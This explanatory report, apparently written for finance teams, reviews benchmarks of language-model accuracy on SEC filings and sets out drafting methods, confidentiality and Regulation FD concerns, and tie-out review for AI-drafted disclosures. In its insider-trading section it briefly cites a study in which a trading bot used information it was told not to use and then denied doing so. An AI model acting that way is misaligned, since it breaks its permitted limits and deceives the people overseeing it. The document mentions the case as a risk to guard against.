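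*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can restore figures removed from real MD&A text. The researchers took 10-Ks that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024, picked ten sentences at random from each MD&A, and blanked out one number at a time along with its unit. The model saw the sentence with the gap, the sentences on either side, the section's tables with the sentence introducing each one, and a hint about whether the answer was a percentage or an amount. A correct answer had to match the original after rounding and have the right unit. *FAITH* counts any other answer as a hallucination, so the term covers subtraction errors as well as numbers with no source.

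The final test has 2,406 figures from 453 companies. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 95.6% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. All three date from 2025. Among small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Llama 3.1 8B recovered 47.5% and Qwen 3 8B 30.6%.

GPT-4.1 was right about 91% of the time when the number was in a single table cell and 90% when it had to compare one measure across periods or categories. Its accuracy fell to 78% when it had to combine two measures, as in a profit margin, and to three out of ten when the calculation needed three or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy hardly declined. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the best models fail on 10–20% of the most complex calculations, based on ten figures, of which Gemini missed one and Claude two. In a smaller set that financial experts labelled by hand, Claude and GPT-4.1 each got only three of the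 eight hardest figures right. Harder calculations clearly cause more errors, but these samples are too small to show how many more.

In one of the hard cases, models had to work out the hidden price that a property fund had paid for 90% of a venture. The venture had bought a shopping centre called Mohawk Commons for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of that price and answered $55.9 million, ignoring the mortgage. A table elsewhere in the section gave an 18.1% share of the debt as $7.2 million, so the whole debt was just under $40 million. That left about $22.4 million of equity, and 90% of it is the right answer, $20.2 million. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out. The wrong answer was plausible and came from a simple calculation, and a reviewer could easily make the same mistake.

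FAITH is probably somewhat easier than real reporting work because it includes only figures that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all classified as answerable from the context. This filter removes ambiguous cases, but it also favours those three models, which were later tested on the benchmark.

Mistakes with units account for a large share of the errors, at least in weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B often found the right digits but wrote "$150" where the answer was "$150 million". Zhang and colleagues calculate that correcting this mistake would raise the model's score from 37.0% to 57.7%.

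*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) found the same weakness in ten models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. A company might choose such a model to keep unreleased results on its own machines. The test has 1,000 questions about 90 recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs from 45 large US companies. For each question, the model sees three pages and must give the number and an exact quotation that contains it. In 125 questions the number is missing, and the model should say so.

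On answerable questions, the best model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered correctly with a valid quotation 82.7% of the time, and the worst did so 17.1% of the time. Across all ten models, accuracy was 79% for current-period figures in the main financial statements, but 46% for figures about business segments and 41% for numbers in running text.

The models also gave 944 wrong answers that included a genuine quotation containing the number they reported. In 57% of these, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong, and in 30%, the model read the wrong period or column of the correct line. For example, when asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to September 2025, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the right line of four numbers but answered −2,874 instead of the adjacent 3,145. The answer pages for 30 questions never stated the units, which partly explains some of the unit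 errors, but excluding those questions only lowers the 57% to 54%.

Letting a model reason at length before answering reduced such errors in all five ranked models that had this option, and significantly in four. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Nandula worked alone and had an AI assistant review the question samples. The pattern is credible because it agrees with FAITH, which used different filings and a different method.

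### Several companies and several years

MD&A compares one period with another in almost every paragraph. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make such comparisons, using 2,472 SEC filings by 43 companies between 2020 and 2025. The test has three sets of 2,500 questions. Questions in the first set ask about a single passage of a filing, those in the second compare companies in the same sector, and those in the third follow one company over several years. A language model generated the questions, two models screened them, and people then checked each question and recalculated the numbers.

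In the main experiment, the 17 models received the correct passages, so they didn't have to search for them. Three of the models, including GPT-5, also graded the answers. An answer counts as partial if it is sound but leaves out key information, and as incorrect if it contains a factual error or contradiction. The table compares human experts with GPT-5 using web search, the best model on the two harder sets.

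| Questions about | GPT-5: correct / partial / incorrect | Experts: correct / partial / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 43% / 41% / 15% | 92% / 7% / 1% |
| Several companies | 44% / 27% / 29% | 83% / 15% / 3% |
| Several years | 44% / 32% / 24% | 86% / 13% / 2% |

GPT-5 gave about the same share of fully correct answers on all three sets, but its answers contained factual errors much more often when it had to compare years or companies. The average share of correct answers across all 17 models, however, fell from 29% on single passages to 14% across years and 10% across companies. Fin-R1, an open model trained for finance, did best on single passages at 57%, but scored 3% on comparisons between companies. A company that tests a drafting tool on one table at a time could therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy.

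Jiang and colleagues sort the failures into thirteen types in four groups: retrieval, generation, financial reasoning and comprehension. They use "hallucination" more narrowly than FAITH does, only for invented content such as a made-up attribute, comparison or trend. Contradictions of the source, mismatched periods and numerical errors are separate types. Invented trends and mismatched periods were most common in the questions about several years. The models also misunderstood many of those questions, and often summarised each year without describing the change between them.

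In one answer covering several years, a model swapped the revenue percentages for 2022 and 2023. The source gave 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, so the model reported a rise instead of a fall. A reviewer who checked only that both numbers appeared in the source would have missed the error. In another answer, a model attributed a different company's improved cash position to Cadiz, whose cash position had deteriorated, and mixed 2021 data into a comparison for 2020.

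A language model that confuses two similar names may do so consistently. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) wrote synthetic financial texts with easily confused entities and had models summarise each text repeatedly. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all the summaries had essentially the same meaning, so a second draft would usually have repeated the mistake.

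Fin-RATE's "incorrect" column is a better measure of false statements than its headline accuracy, which also counts against models the incomplete answers that may contain nothing false. But the column can't be read directly as an error rate for a 10-Q, because the questions ask for analysis and one wrong part makes the whole answer count as incorrect.

### Long reports

Length makes the right passage harder to find. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked 20 models six standard questions about each of 495 annual reports from around the world, some over 700 pages long. Search software picked five passages of about 1,000 tokens for each question. On average, the models answered 77.9% of questions correctly when these passages contained the necessary information and 12.0% when they didn't. Nearly half of all failures came from retrieval.

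Fin-RATE's retrieval experiment had a similar result. When software chose the passages, GPT-5 correctly answered at most 26% of a sample of single-passage questions, compared with 43% of the full set when it had the right text. Neither study measures how well a model reads a 200-page document when given the whole text, so both are mainly evidence about search.

Spörer also reports the lowest hallucination rates of any of these studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 0.08%, the human annotators' was 2.8%, and Mistral 3's was 13.0%. But if a model misreads a table and attaches a number from the text to the wrong year or label, Spörer counts the answer as wrong but not as a hallucination. Under FAITH's rules, the same answer would be a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 76.6% of the questions correctly, so despite its very low hallucination rate, it could still make many errors that would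 matter in a filing.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, 88.4%, compared with 82.8% for the human annotators. The comparison favours the models because their scores leave out questions where the search failed, while the annotators had to find everything in the full report themselves. It also favours them because Claude Opus 4.6 graded most of the answers, including its own.

Some failures came from unfamiliar conventions. Only two of the 20 models gave the correct 2023 revenue growth for Bajaj Finance, an Indian lender, and six invented a growth rate. The company's report spreads its financial data over several tables that define the fiscal year differently. A US company with an unusual fiscal year or a recent change in its segments might cause similar trouble, though no study here tests that.

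### How current models score

The best-known early result, which Spörer cites, is GPT-4's score of 19% on FinanceBench in 2023. However, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* that GPT-4 Turbo's results on that benchmark varied with how the filing was provided to it.

FAITH and Fin-RATE appear to have no published scores for the models that companies are most likely to use in December 2026. The newest comparison comes from the testing company Vals AI. *Finance Agent v2* describes its benchmark as covering the work of entry-level analysts who answer difficult questions about public company filings. The model must find the right source, apply the right financial convention and carry exact numbers through several steps.

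Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 of Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark with 69.5% on 19 November 2026, according to the company's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 60.8%. In June, Claude Opus 4.7 led version 1.1 with 64.4%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the top score of 48.3%, The Decoder reported.

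The failure rate of the best model has therefore fallen from about 52% to 31%, a drop of about two-fifths. This is only a rough measure of progress because Vals AI changed the test during that time, and if the newer version is harder, the drop understates the improvement. An agent can also fail a question because it didn't find the right filing, so 31% is not the share of false sentences to expect in a draft.

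Paying more for a model seems to make little difference on this test. The top 20 models all score between 62.9% and 69.5%, and Inkling 2 Small, at $0.18 a question, is only two points behind Claude Fable 5.2, at $4.83. Either the remaining questions are hard for every current model, or reasonable analysts would disagree about some of the answers. The published scores aren't enough to tell which.

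Simple look-ups were fairly reliable in 2025, when the best models in FAITH got more than nine out of ten right. Newer models probably do better, but there are no scores on the same questions to show by how much. No published result supports treating the newer models' errors as negligible.

### From answering questions to drafting

In all of these tests, the model answers questions about documents that companies have already published. A drafting tool works from ledgers, spreadsheets, emails and last quarter's text, and has to choose what to write as well as which numbers to use. In FAITH, the model only filled a gap in an existing sentence. The test can't detect unsupported explanations from the model, because the company's staff had already written the explanation.

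FAITH's preparatory work also suggests how much drafting depends on internal records. Experts looked at 1,124 numbers in the MD&A of nine companies and judged that a reader could work out only 300 of them from the section's tables and nearby text. Nearly three-quarters must have come from elsewhere, such as an operating report or a manager. A model that has only the financial statements can't produce those numbers correctly.

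Drafting from a company's internal records could be harder or easier than these tests. The records contain superseded versions, unexplained abbreviations and figures that someone will adjust later. But a company can give the model a short set of clearly labelled tables in the same layout every quarter. No published study appears to have measured error rates in drafts written from internal records.

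The closest substitute is a test in which models write whole documents. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI systems write 1,440 investment memos on 30 large companies, covering the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. The systems were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-flash. For each memo, the model received the 10-Q or 10-K, the earnings release and, where available, the slides and call transcript. The instructions limited the text to 900–1,200 words plus a table, banned unsupported figures and allowed causal explanations only if the sources gave them.

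Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each one against the same documents. A claim counted as refuted only if matching evidence directly contradicted it. The 5% to 11% of claims that the software could neither confirm nor contradict did not count as errors.

Only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims were refuted, depending on the system. But a memo contained about 50 to 60 claims, and between 37% and 41% of the memos had at least one that the filings contradicted. The errors were not spread evenly. Codex made 63 claims per memo, of which 1.77% were refuted. If these had fallen at random, the share of its memos with at least one would have been

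1 − (1 − 0.0177)<sup>63</sup> ≈ 68%

The actual share was 37% because Codex's errors bunched together, with six or more in 25 of its 360 memos. The earlier calculation for a draft with 60 explanations assumed independent errors, so it may also be too pessimistic. When errors bunch, one error in a draft is a good reason to suspect others.

Wrong numerical values made up 61% of Codex's refuted claims and between 75% and 88% of the other systems'. Wrong growth calculations made up 6% to 25%. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely also found swapped rows in a guidance table, confusion between operating cash flow and free cash flow, and statements about events after the period. The software tends to miss these statements because nothing in the period's documents contradicts them.

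Luo and colleagues reproduce a Codex memo on Home Depot's fourth quarter of fiscal 2024 that contains several errors in a few lines. It gives quarterly sales of $39.7 billion, then building-materials sales of $52.8 billion for the same quarter, which can only be a figure for a longer period. It reports that decor sales fell 0.3%, then states in the next sentence that no listed driver declined. Because the language is fluent and the figures look precise, a tired reviewer could easily miss these two mistakes.

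People who checked 200 of the refuted claims agreed with the software on 188, so the count of contradictions is fairly solid. The number of errors the software missed is less certain, because the paper describes a human check of claims marked as supported but has placeholders where the results should be. The true error rate could therefore be higher than 1.8%. The memos were also uncorrected first drafts, so they are a reasonable guide to what a disclosure team might receive from a model, but not to what the team would publish.

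Citations in longer texts can be wrong too. *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers about filings, includes an example in which a model compared two water utilities. The model failed to cite one passage that supported its answer and cited two that were irrelevant.

### Missing facts and lost caveats

A model can mislead by leaving something out. In Luo and colleagues' test, Codex wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a measure when the filing or release contained it. The other three systems made this mistake twice between them. In its Home Depot memo, Codex wrote three times that comparable sales growth was "not disclosed", although the earnings release reports a 0.8% increase. The model had instructions to say that information was not disclosed rather than infer it. These were meant to prevent invented figures, but Codex seems to have applied them too readily and made false statements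 as a result.

Fin-RATE comes closest to measuring how often models omit information. On questions about a single passage, 41% of GPT-5's answers were factually sound but lacked key information, compared with 7% of the experts' answers. The missing information could be one of several figures listed in the reference answer rather than a warning or condition, so the rate for dropped qualifiers alone is probably lower.

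Summaries are particularly risky because they have to leave things out. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) describes two summaries of a Lockheed Martin earnings call. Management had said it could not quantify the opportunity from Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, until the government settled the design and budget. Management had also taken charges on older helicopter and missile programmes and said it could not rule out more problems. GPT-5.4 mini's summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and omitted the warning about older programmes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summary included both caveats.

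The researchers then asked another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for an investment decision. It was neutral after reading the source text or DeepSeek's summary, but positive after reading GPT-5.4 mini's. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the problem, so it can't show how often summaries lose caveats. A human investor might also have reacted differently.

The same thing could happen when a company condenses a long MD&A into a release or a few minutes of prepared remarks. Checking the figures against the records would not catch it, because the misleading sentence about Golden Dome contains no figure. The reviewer would have to compare the summary with the full text and look for missing conditions and warnings. If such a sentence reached investors, the company could find it harder to rely on the safe harbour for forward-looking statements.

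## Choosing what the model drafts and what data it sees

Before anyone writes a prompt, a company must decide which passages the model will draft, where the figures and reasons in them will come from, and which systems may hold unpublished results.

### Which passages to hand over

ON Semiconductor uses AI most in sections with few numbers. That keeps wrong figures out of the draft, but it also gives the model the passages that are hardest to check. Anyone with access to the ledger can check a revenue figure in seconds, but checking why revenue changed may require a call to the sales manager who knows the reason.

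The table lists six common tasks from lowest risk to highest, based on how easily staff could find an error and how much harm a missed one would do. No published study appears to have ranked them, so the order is a judgement.

| Task | Finding an error | Cost of a missed error | Sensible use of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsing analysts' questions | Easy, since executives know the business | Low, unless an executive repeats a wrong answer on the call | Draft questions freely; check suggested answers |
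| Non-GAAP reconciliations | Easy, since the column must add up | High, because the result often leads the release | Let a spreadsheet build the table |
| Prepared remarks | Easy for figures, harder for tone and forecasts | Fraud claims; no outsider checks the script | Draft from the approved release |
| Shareholder letters | Harder, since claims come from all over the business | Depends on how the company publishes the letter | Draft from notes by the executive who signs it |
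| Explanations of changes in MD&A | Easy for figures, hard for causes | Liability without fault if the text enters a share offering | Draft only from causes that someone has recorded |
| Risk factor updates | Hardest, since the usual error is an outdated or missing risk | The same as for MD&A | List passages that may be out of date; let people rewrite them |

Preparing for questions on an earnings call is a good first use for a model. Pfizer's models predict questions in a closed environment that holds only internal documents, according to IR Impact's *Responsible AI adoption in IR* (2026). A company without such a system can generate questions from its published reports and its competitors' calls, without using confidential data.

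A non-GAAP reconciliation lists every adjustment between the figure under accounting rules and the company's own measure. It requires arithmetic and a decision about what to exclude, and a language model is the wrong tool for both. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on financial calculations. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 29 of 100 right, and GPT-5 got 49 of the 50 it attempted. Ordinary Python code got all of them right. A single wrong digit can be embarrassing. In 2024, Lyft accidentally added a zero in an earnings presentation and had to issue a "massive correction" (Securities Docket, *SEC Chair Gensler Addresses AI Disclosures by Public Companies, Financial Firms*).

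Prepared remarks carry a different risk, because a model can change the message without changing any numbers. To study how wording affects analysts, *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) used a model to rewrite chief executives' presentations in different language with the same figures. A finance team that asks for a "tighter" script may accidentally get a more confident one. The officer who delivers the script will at least read every sentence, which can't be assumed for a long filing like a 10-Q.

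A model is more useful for checking risk factors than for drafting them. It can compare last year's text with recent board papers and 8-Ks and list each risk described with "could" or "may" that has since occurred. Staff can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. If the model misses a risk, the company is no worse off than before, provided that staff still do their own review.

### One paragraph, three methods

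The invented company's revenue rose from $421 million to $437 million. Suppose the final analysis, dated 14 October, attributes a $19 million increase to higher prices in Europe and a $3 million decrease to lower volumes. In an earlier version, dated 9 October, the figures were $21 million and $5 million.

Free prompting is the method behind the earlier draft about Europe, in which the analyst supplies only last quarter's paragraph and the new revenue table. The model might write:

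> Revenue increased 4% to $437 million from $421 million, driven by higher volumes in Europe. Demand remained healthy across our markets.

Sample text in a prompt can make a model overlook changes in the data. *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (Koraag, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes drafting tools built for controllers at Getinge, a Swedish company. Code calculated the changes in sales and orders by product and region, and the model only had to summarise them. When the prompt included sample summaries, GPT-4o sometimes copied their structure and ignored important differences in the data. Without samples, it described the trends more accurately but in the wrong format.

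Two Getinge staff reviewed 20 summaries from GPT-4o and 20 from a small local model. They found missing drivers, poor judgement about which changes mattered most, and some unclear or wrong regions. GPT-4o once left out a product line that, according to the expert's summary, had fallen in every region. Accurate calculations therefore don't ensure a good explanation. The word "driver" can also mislead, because a table of sales by region can show that Europe accounted for the growth but not why Europe grew. Explaining that requires data on prices and volumes or a person who knows the market.

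The second method is retrieval over a closed set of documents. Staff put the ledger extract, the price and volume analysis and the sales managers' notes in one folder, and the model may use nothing else. The result might be:

> Revenue increased 4% to $437 million from $421 million. Higher selling prices in Europe added $21 million, partly offset by a $5 million reduction from lower volumes.

The paragraph now gives the right cause, and the model can link both amounts to a document. But someone left the superseded 9 October version in the folder. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong, because 21 minus 5 is 16, which matches the increase in revenue. A closed set of documents works only if one person is responsible for removing superseded files.

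In a template, the model writes the sentence with field names where the facts will go:

`Revenue {direction} {percent} to {current} from {prior}. {cause_1} added {amount_1}, while {cause_2} reduced revenue by {amount_2}.`

Software then fills the fields from the ledger and the final analysis:

> Revenue increased 4% to $437 million from $421 million. Higher selling prices in Europe added $19 million, while lower volumes reduced revenue by $3 million.

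The software chooses "increased" by comparing the two totals. The cause fields hold wording that a named manager has approved, and if one is empty, the software stops instead of letting the model supply a reason. *Auditable by Construction* (2026) proposes a similar design for internal variance analysis, which attaches written comments on causes to the variances they explain. It illustrates the design with a synthetic company, so it doesn't show how well the design works in practice. The template also helps with late adjustments, because the software can refill the release, the slides and the 10-Q from the same fields.

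| Method | Errors it mostly prevents | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Free prompting | None reliably, although strong models copy most figures correctly | Invented causes, outdated text, wrong periods, lost qualifiers |
| Retrieval over approved documents | Invented causes and outdated text, if the right documents are there | Superseded versions, wrong periods and units, lost qualifiers, omissions |
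| Template with ledger figures | Miscopied figures, bad arithmetic, wrong signs; invented causes, if a person must supply the cause | Errors in the ledger or in the link to it, misleading words between fields, facts that have no field |

Research on templates supports the main claim, that the figures come out right, but also shows its limits. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had models write basketball reports with field references instead of values. More than 99% of the references pointed to the right field. In a separate test with 60 people, readers who could see the source of each number decided 20% faster whether a report contained an error, but were no better at finding errors. The researchers also warn that the words around a correct figure can still be false. In the revenue example, a model could falsely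 write "as we expected" before an accurate number.

A template also fails if it draws on the wrong record. When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their system how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed, it answered with sample figures for AMD under NVIDIA's name. Every number passed the automatic check, which compared the answer with the system's own calculations but did not verify that the figures belonged to the company in the question. The same mistake could happen with a company's subsidiaries or segments, so each field needs a label for entity, period and unit as well as a value.

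Someone also has to choose which facts go into the draft. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a template whose fields a model selected, running it repeatedly on the same statistical results. Only 61.1% of the reported numerical content stayed the same between runs. Reproducibility rose by 37.4 percentage points when the findings, figures, direction and permitted strength of language were fixed before the model wrote. The tests used brain scans and clinical trials, not company accounts, and repeating the same content does not make it correct. But a finance team would probably see the same problem if it let a model decide which three of eight variances to explain, and the model could leave out the unwelcome ones.

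Training a model further on the company's old reports to teach it the house style may introduce errors. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) found that models trained further on financial text inserted memorised phrases and figures regardless of the input. One model included a phrase about operating cash flow in 97% of its outputs, and in one example the models replaced growth of 142% with figures of 11% to 14%. The original model did none of this before the extra training.

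Templates take effort to build, so they suit paragraphs that recur every quarter, as most of those in MD&A do. Retrieval is better for shareholder letters and remarks, where the content changes more. Free prompting is adequate for rehearsal.

### Unreleased results in a public chatbot

When an employee pastes a draft release into a free chatbot, a copy goes to the vendor's servers. Reed Smith's *Using AI to Review Draft SEC Filings and Other Sensitive Documents* notes that providers of consumer tools generally reserve the right to train on what users enter and to keep it indefinitely. The law firm says it is already seeing such problems among its clients.

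A vendor's employee, a hacker or someone who opens a carelessly shared chat link could read quarterly results entered into a chatbot before the company publishes them. The chatbot itself is unlikely to repeat the results to a trader before then, because companies usually publish within weeks and a vendor would rarely train and release a new model on the data that quickly. The risk of a leak through training is greater for information that stays secret longer, such as a merger under negotiation.

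Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") is the SEC rule that stops companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. eCFR's *§ 243.100 General rule regarding selective disclosure* lists the recipients it covers: brokers, investment advisers, large fund managers, investment funds, people associated with them, and shareholders who could foreseeably trade on the information. AI vendors are not listed as a category. Reed Smith warns that a chief financial officer who pastes deal terms into an unsecured tool "may be creating" a selective disclosure problem, and Orrick's *Investor Relations and Generative AI* (2023) points out that unintentional disclosures can also break the rule. Under the rule's wording, though, the company would probably be in breach only if the vendor fell into a listed category, for instance as a shareholder likely to trade, or if the information reached someone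 who did.

Whether the regulation applies also depends on who pasted the material. Under eCFR's *§ 243.101 Definitions*, it covers directors, executive officers, investor relations officers and other staff who regularly talk to investors or market professionals. An accountant who never talks to them is generally not covered. The definitions also exclude foreign private issuers, which include many non-US companies with American listings.

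If a covered disclosure does happen, the deadline for publishing the information depends on what the person who disclosed it knew. If they knew, or were reckless in not knowing, that it was material and non-public, the disclosure is "intentional" and the company must publish the information at the same moment, so it will have missed the deadline by the time anyone notices the paste. For other disclosures, the company must publish promptly after a senior official learns of the problem, and no later than 24 hours afterwards or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. If the chief financial officer of the invented company learned of such a disclosure at 3 p.m. on Friday 23 October, the company would have to publish by the opening of trading on Monday 26 October at the latest, a day before the planned release.

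The shares may trade for much of that time. Thompson Hine's *Securities Quarterly Update Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Nasdaq planned to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on 6 December 2026, and advises companies to revisit their procedures for leaks.

A confidentiality agreement removes most of the Regulation FD problem, because the rule exempts disclosures to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. According to an SEC staff answer reproduced in PwC's *Section 101. Rule 100*, the recipient does not also have to promise not to trade.

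The same agreement matters for insider trading. In *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (2026), Michael, Griswold and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, define insider trading as buying or selling securities on the basis of material non-public information, in breach of a duty of trust and with scienter. They know of no reported case about insider trading by or through an AI model. But a vendor's employee who read a draft release and bought shares would be an ordinary human defendant. Under eCFR's *§ 240.10b5-2 Duties of trust or confidence in misappropriation insider trading cases*, a person who agrees to keep information in confidence has a duty of trust or confidence. If the vendor had not promised the company confidentiality, prosecutors would probably have to rely on the employee's duty to the vendor instead.

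The company's own staff may be the more likely source of trouble. If a company-wide assistant can search shared drives, a salesperson who asks how the quarter went could get an answer from the draft release. Telling the model to keep results secret is not enough. Michael and colleagues cite a 2023 British study in which a trading bot used information it had been told not to use, then denied it. They write for banks and investment firms, but their advice to separate data and limit who can query it applies here too. The drafting folder should be open only to people whom the company already bars from trading before results.

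UK and EU market abuse rules cover a broader range of recipients than Regulation FD. They prohibit a person from disclosing inside information to anyone else except in the normal course of a job or duties. An employee who pastes results into a public chatbot against company policy would struggle to rely on that exception, although it is unsettled whether typing into software counts as disclosure to a person.

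### What the contract should cover

The investor relations body NIRI has a policy, which Pondel helped to write, of never putting material non-public information into an AI tool unless the tool meets the company's security requirements and management has approved it for that particular use. Even a paid personal account does not meet these conditions. An IR Impact article by an engineer at the software vendor Irwin describes such accounts as suitable only for non-sensitive work.

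Reed Smith recommends that the contract bar the vendor from training on inputs, bind it to confidentiality, and require it to delete data on request and when the contract ends. The firm also recommends an independent security certification (SOC 2 Type II or equivalent), clear terms on where the data is stored, and logs that the company can export. The company wants the vendor to keep as little as possible but needs a full record, so it should export the logs before the vendor deletes them.

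A vendor that promises not to train on a company's prompts may still let its staff read them to investigate misuse, so the contract should specify who may do this and when. If the tool can search the web, it may also send part of a prompt to a search engine that the contract does not cover. The company can switch off web search when drafting unreleased results.

Removing the company's name gives little protection. Reed Smith warns that context can still identify a company, and in the revenue example anyone could look up last year's published $421 million. A template protects the data better because the model can write the sentence from field names without receiving the new figures.

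A company can avoid vendors by running a model on its own machines, but the quality is somewhat lower. Getinge's rules barred staff from sending non-public financial information to outside models, so Koraag and colleagues first tried small local ones. The smallest often responded to a request for a summary with computer code. Somewhat larger ones ran slowly on office hardware and still missed obvious trends. Small models have since improved, but Nandula's tests showed that they still often misread units and periods.

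### What to record

A company may have to show, perhaps years later, how a sentence got into a filing. Courts do read executives' conversations with chatbots. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a March 2026 opinion in which a Delaware court found that a gaming company's chief executive had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching a $500 million acquisition agreement. *Guidance Responsible Use AI in Reporting* (2023) recommends documenting AI use throughout the reporting process, and Reed Smith advises capturing the prompt, the output and any material versions in between.

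For the revenue paragraph, a useful record would contain:

- The exact model version, the date and the settings. A product name such as "ChatGPT" is not enough, because vendors regularly replace the model behind it.
- The full prompt, including any standing instructions that the company's software adds.
- Copies of the sources the model received, so that a reader can see whether it had the analysis of 9 October or 14 October. A link to the folder will not show this once someone has updated the files.
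- The model's original output, each later edit with the editor's name, and the name of the manager who confirmed the price rise.

Staff should save the output itself, because running the same prompt again may produce different text. Consumer tools often don't keep each version, which is another reason to avoid them. Until the results are public, saved outputs need the same access limits as the draft because they contain the same non-public information.

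## Checking a draft before it is released

When an employee writes a sentence in an MD&A, a reviewer can ask them where the facts came from. Often nobody can answer that for a sentence a language model wrote, so the reviewer has to find the support for every claim. Accountants call this a tie-out, which means matching each figure and factual claim in a draft to the record that supports it. Finance teams did tie-outs long before they used language models. In the October schedule described earlier, the tie-out falls in the ten days between the first draft and the audit committee's meeting.

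### Tying out the figures

The team first freezes a version of the draft, because nobody can check a text that colleagues are still editing. Someone other than the person who wrote the prompt then splits it into claims that are each either true or false. The revenue paragraph from the template example has only two sentences:

> Revenue increased 4% to $437 million from $421 million. Higher selling prices in Europe added $19 million, while lower volumes reduced revenue by $3 million.

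A short explanation of a change in revenue can contain six claims: this quarter's revenue, last year's revenue, the percentage change, the effect of prices, the place where prices rose, and the effect of volumes. The checker gives each claim a spreadsheet row that records its source, the source's version and the result of the check. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes checking software that works in a similar way and sorts claims into supported, contradicted and unverifiable. An unverifiable claim should stay open until someone finds evidence for it or deletes it.

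Next, the reviewer matches each figure to the ledger or to a schedule that finance has approved. The reviewer can't rely on another draft, and can rely on a passage the model cites only after opening and reading it. The reviewer also confirms that the source is the current version, because the figures in the superseded analysis of 9 October also add up.

The reviewer then recalculates percentages and totals from the ledger. A reviewer who only recalculated would miss the swapped digits in the cash-flow example. The draft gave $142 million against $131 million a year earlier, and an 8% increase follows from those figures even though one of them is wrong. Rounded figures can also give misleading growth rates. Revenue of $437 million and $421 million, each rounded to the nearest million, is consistent with growth anywhere from 3.6% to 4.0%, so growth reported to one decimal place has to be calculated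 from the unrounded numbers.

Period, unit and sign are worth checking separately, because a reviewer comparing digits tends to stop once they match. If a table in thousands shows a currency loss of (3,200) and the draft gives it as $3.2 billion, the digits match, but the loss is $3.2 million. The reviewer has to read the "in thousands" heading, the column title for the period, and the brackets that mark a loss.

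Then the team compares every document that uses the figure. In the cash-flow example, the comparison looks like this:

| Where operating cash flow for the nine months appears | Figure |
|---|---|
| Ledger | $124 million |
| Cash flow statement in the 10-Q | $124 million |
| XBRL tag on that statement | 124,000,000 |
| MD&A in the 10-Q | $142 million |
| Earnings release | $142 million |
| Call script | $142 million |

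The last three agree because staff copied them from the same draft, so a team that compared only those three would find nothing wrong. The XBRL tag is more useful because it records the measure, period, unit and sign in a form that software can compare with the text.

Tags can also be wrong. A cash flow statement shows a payment for equipment in brackets, but the tag usually takes a positive number because its name already identifies the figure as a payment. Investors' software may read only the tag, so a wrong sign there matters. SEC rules generally don't require tags on the figures in MD&A or the release, so staff have to link those figures to the tagged statements. The company in the October schedule publishes its release three days before it files the 10-Q, so the tags can help staff check the release only if they are ready by 26 October.

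### Causes, omissions and labels

When the draft gives a cause for a result, the team asks the manager responsible for that part of the business to explain the result before showing them the draft, because it is easy to agree with a plausible sentence. Finance then compares the manager's answer with the price and volume data, since a manager may prefer a flattering explanation. Somebody also has to confirm the claims made in short phrases such as "as we expected", "temporary" and "despite weak demand". For a sentence that begins "we believe", the team needs the name of an officer who holds the belief and knows the reasons for it.

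All of these checks start from sentences in the draft, so they can't find a fact that the draft leaves out. To find omissions, the team compares the draft with last quarter's text and asks whether each unchanged sentence is still true and why each deleted one was removed. The team also lists the quarter's events from 8-Ks, board papers, legal claims and customer losses, without looking at the draft, and then searches the draft for each event. This would catch a risk factor stating that tariffs "could" raise costs when they already have. The team also needs to compare a release or script with the full MD&A to find conditions and warnings that the shorter text leaves out.

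Software gives limited help in finding omissions. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in 973 mostly Chinese financial documents and asked models to find them. Some of the errors were missing details that readers would expect, such as the growth rate beside a price. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found just under half of these omissions, and about four in five of the omissions it reported were wrong. A failure to mention a lost customer would be harder to notice, because nothing in the text would look incomplete.

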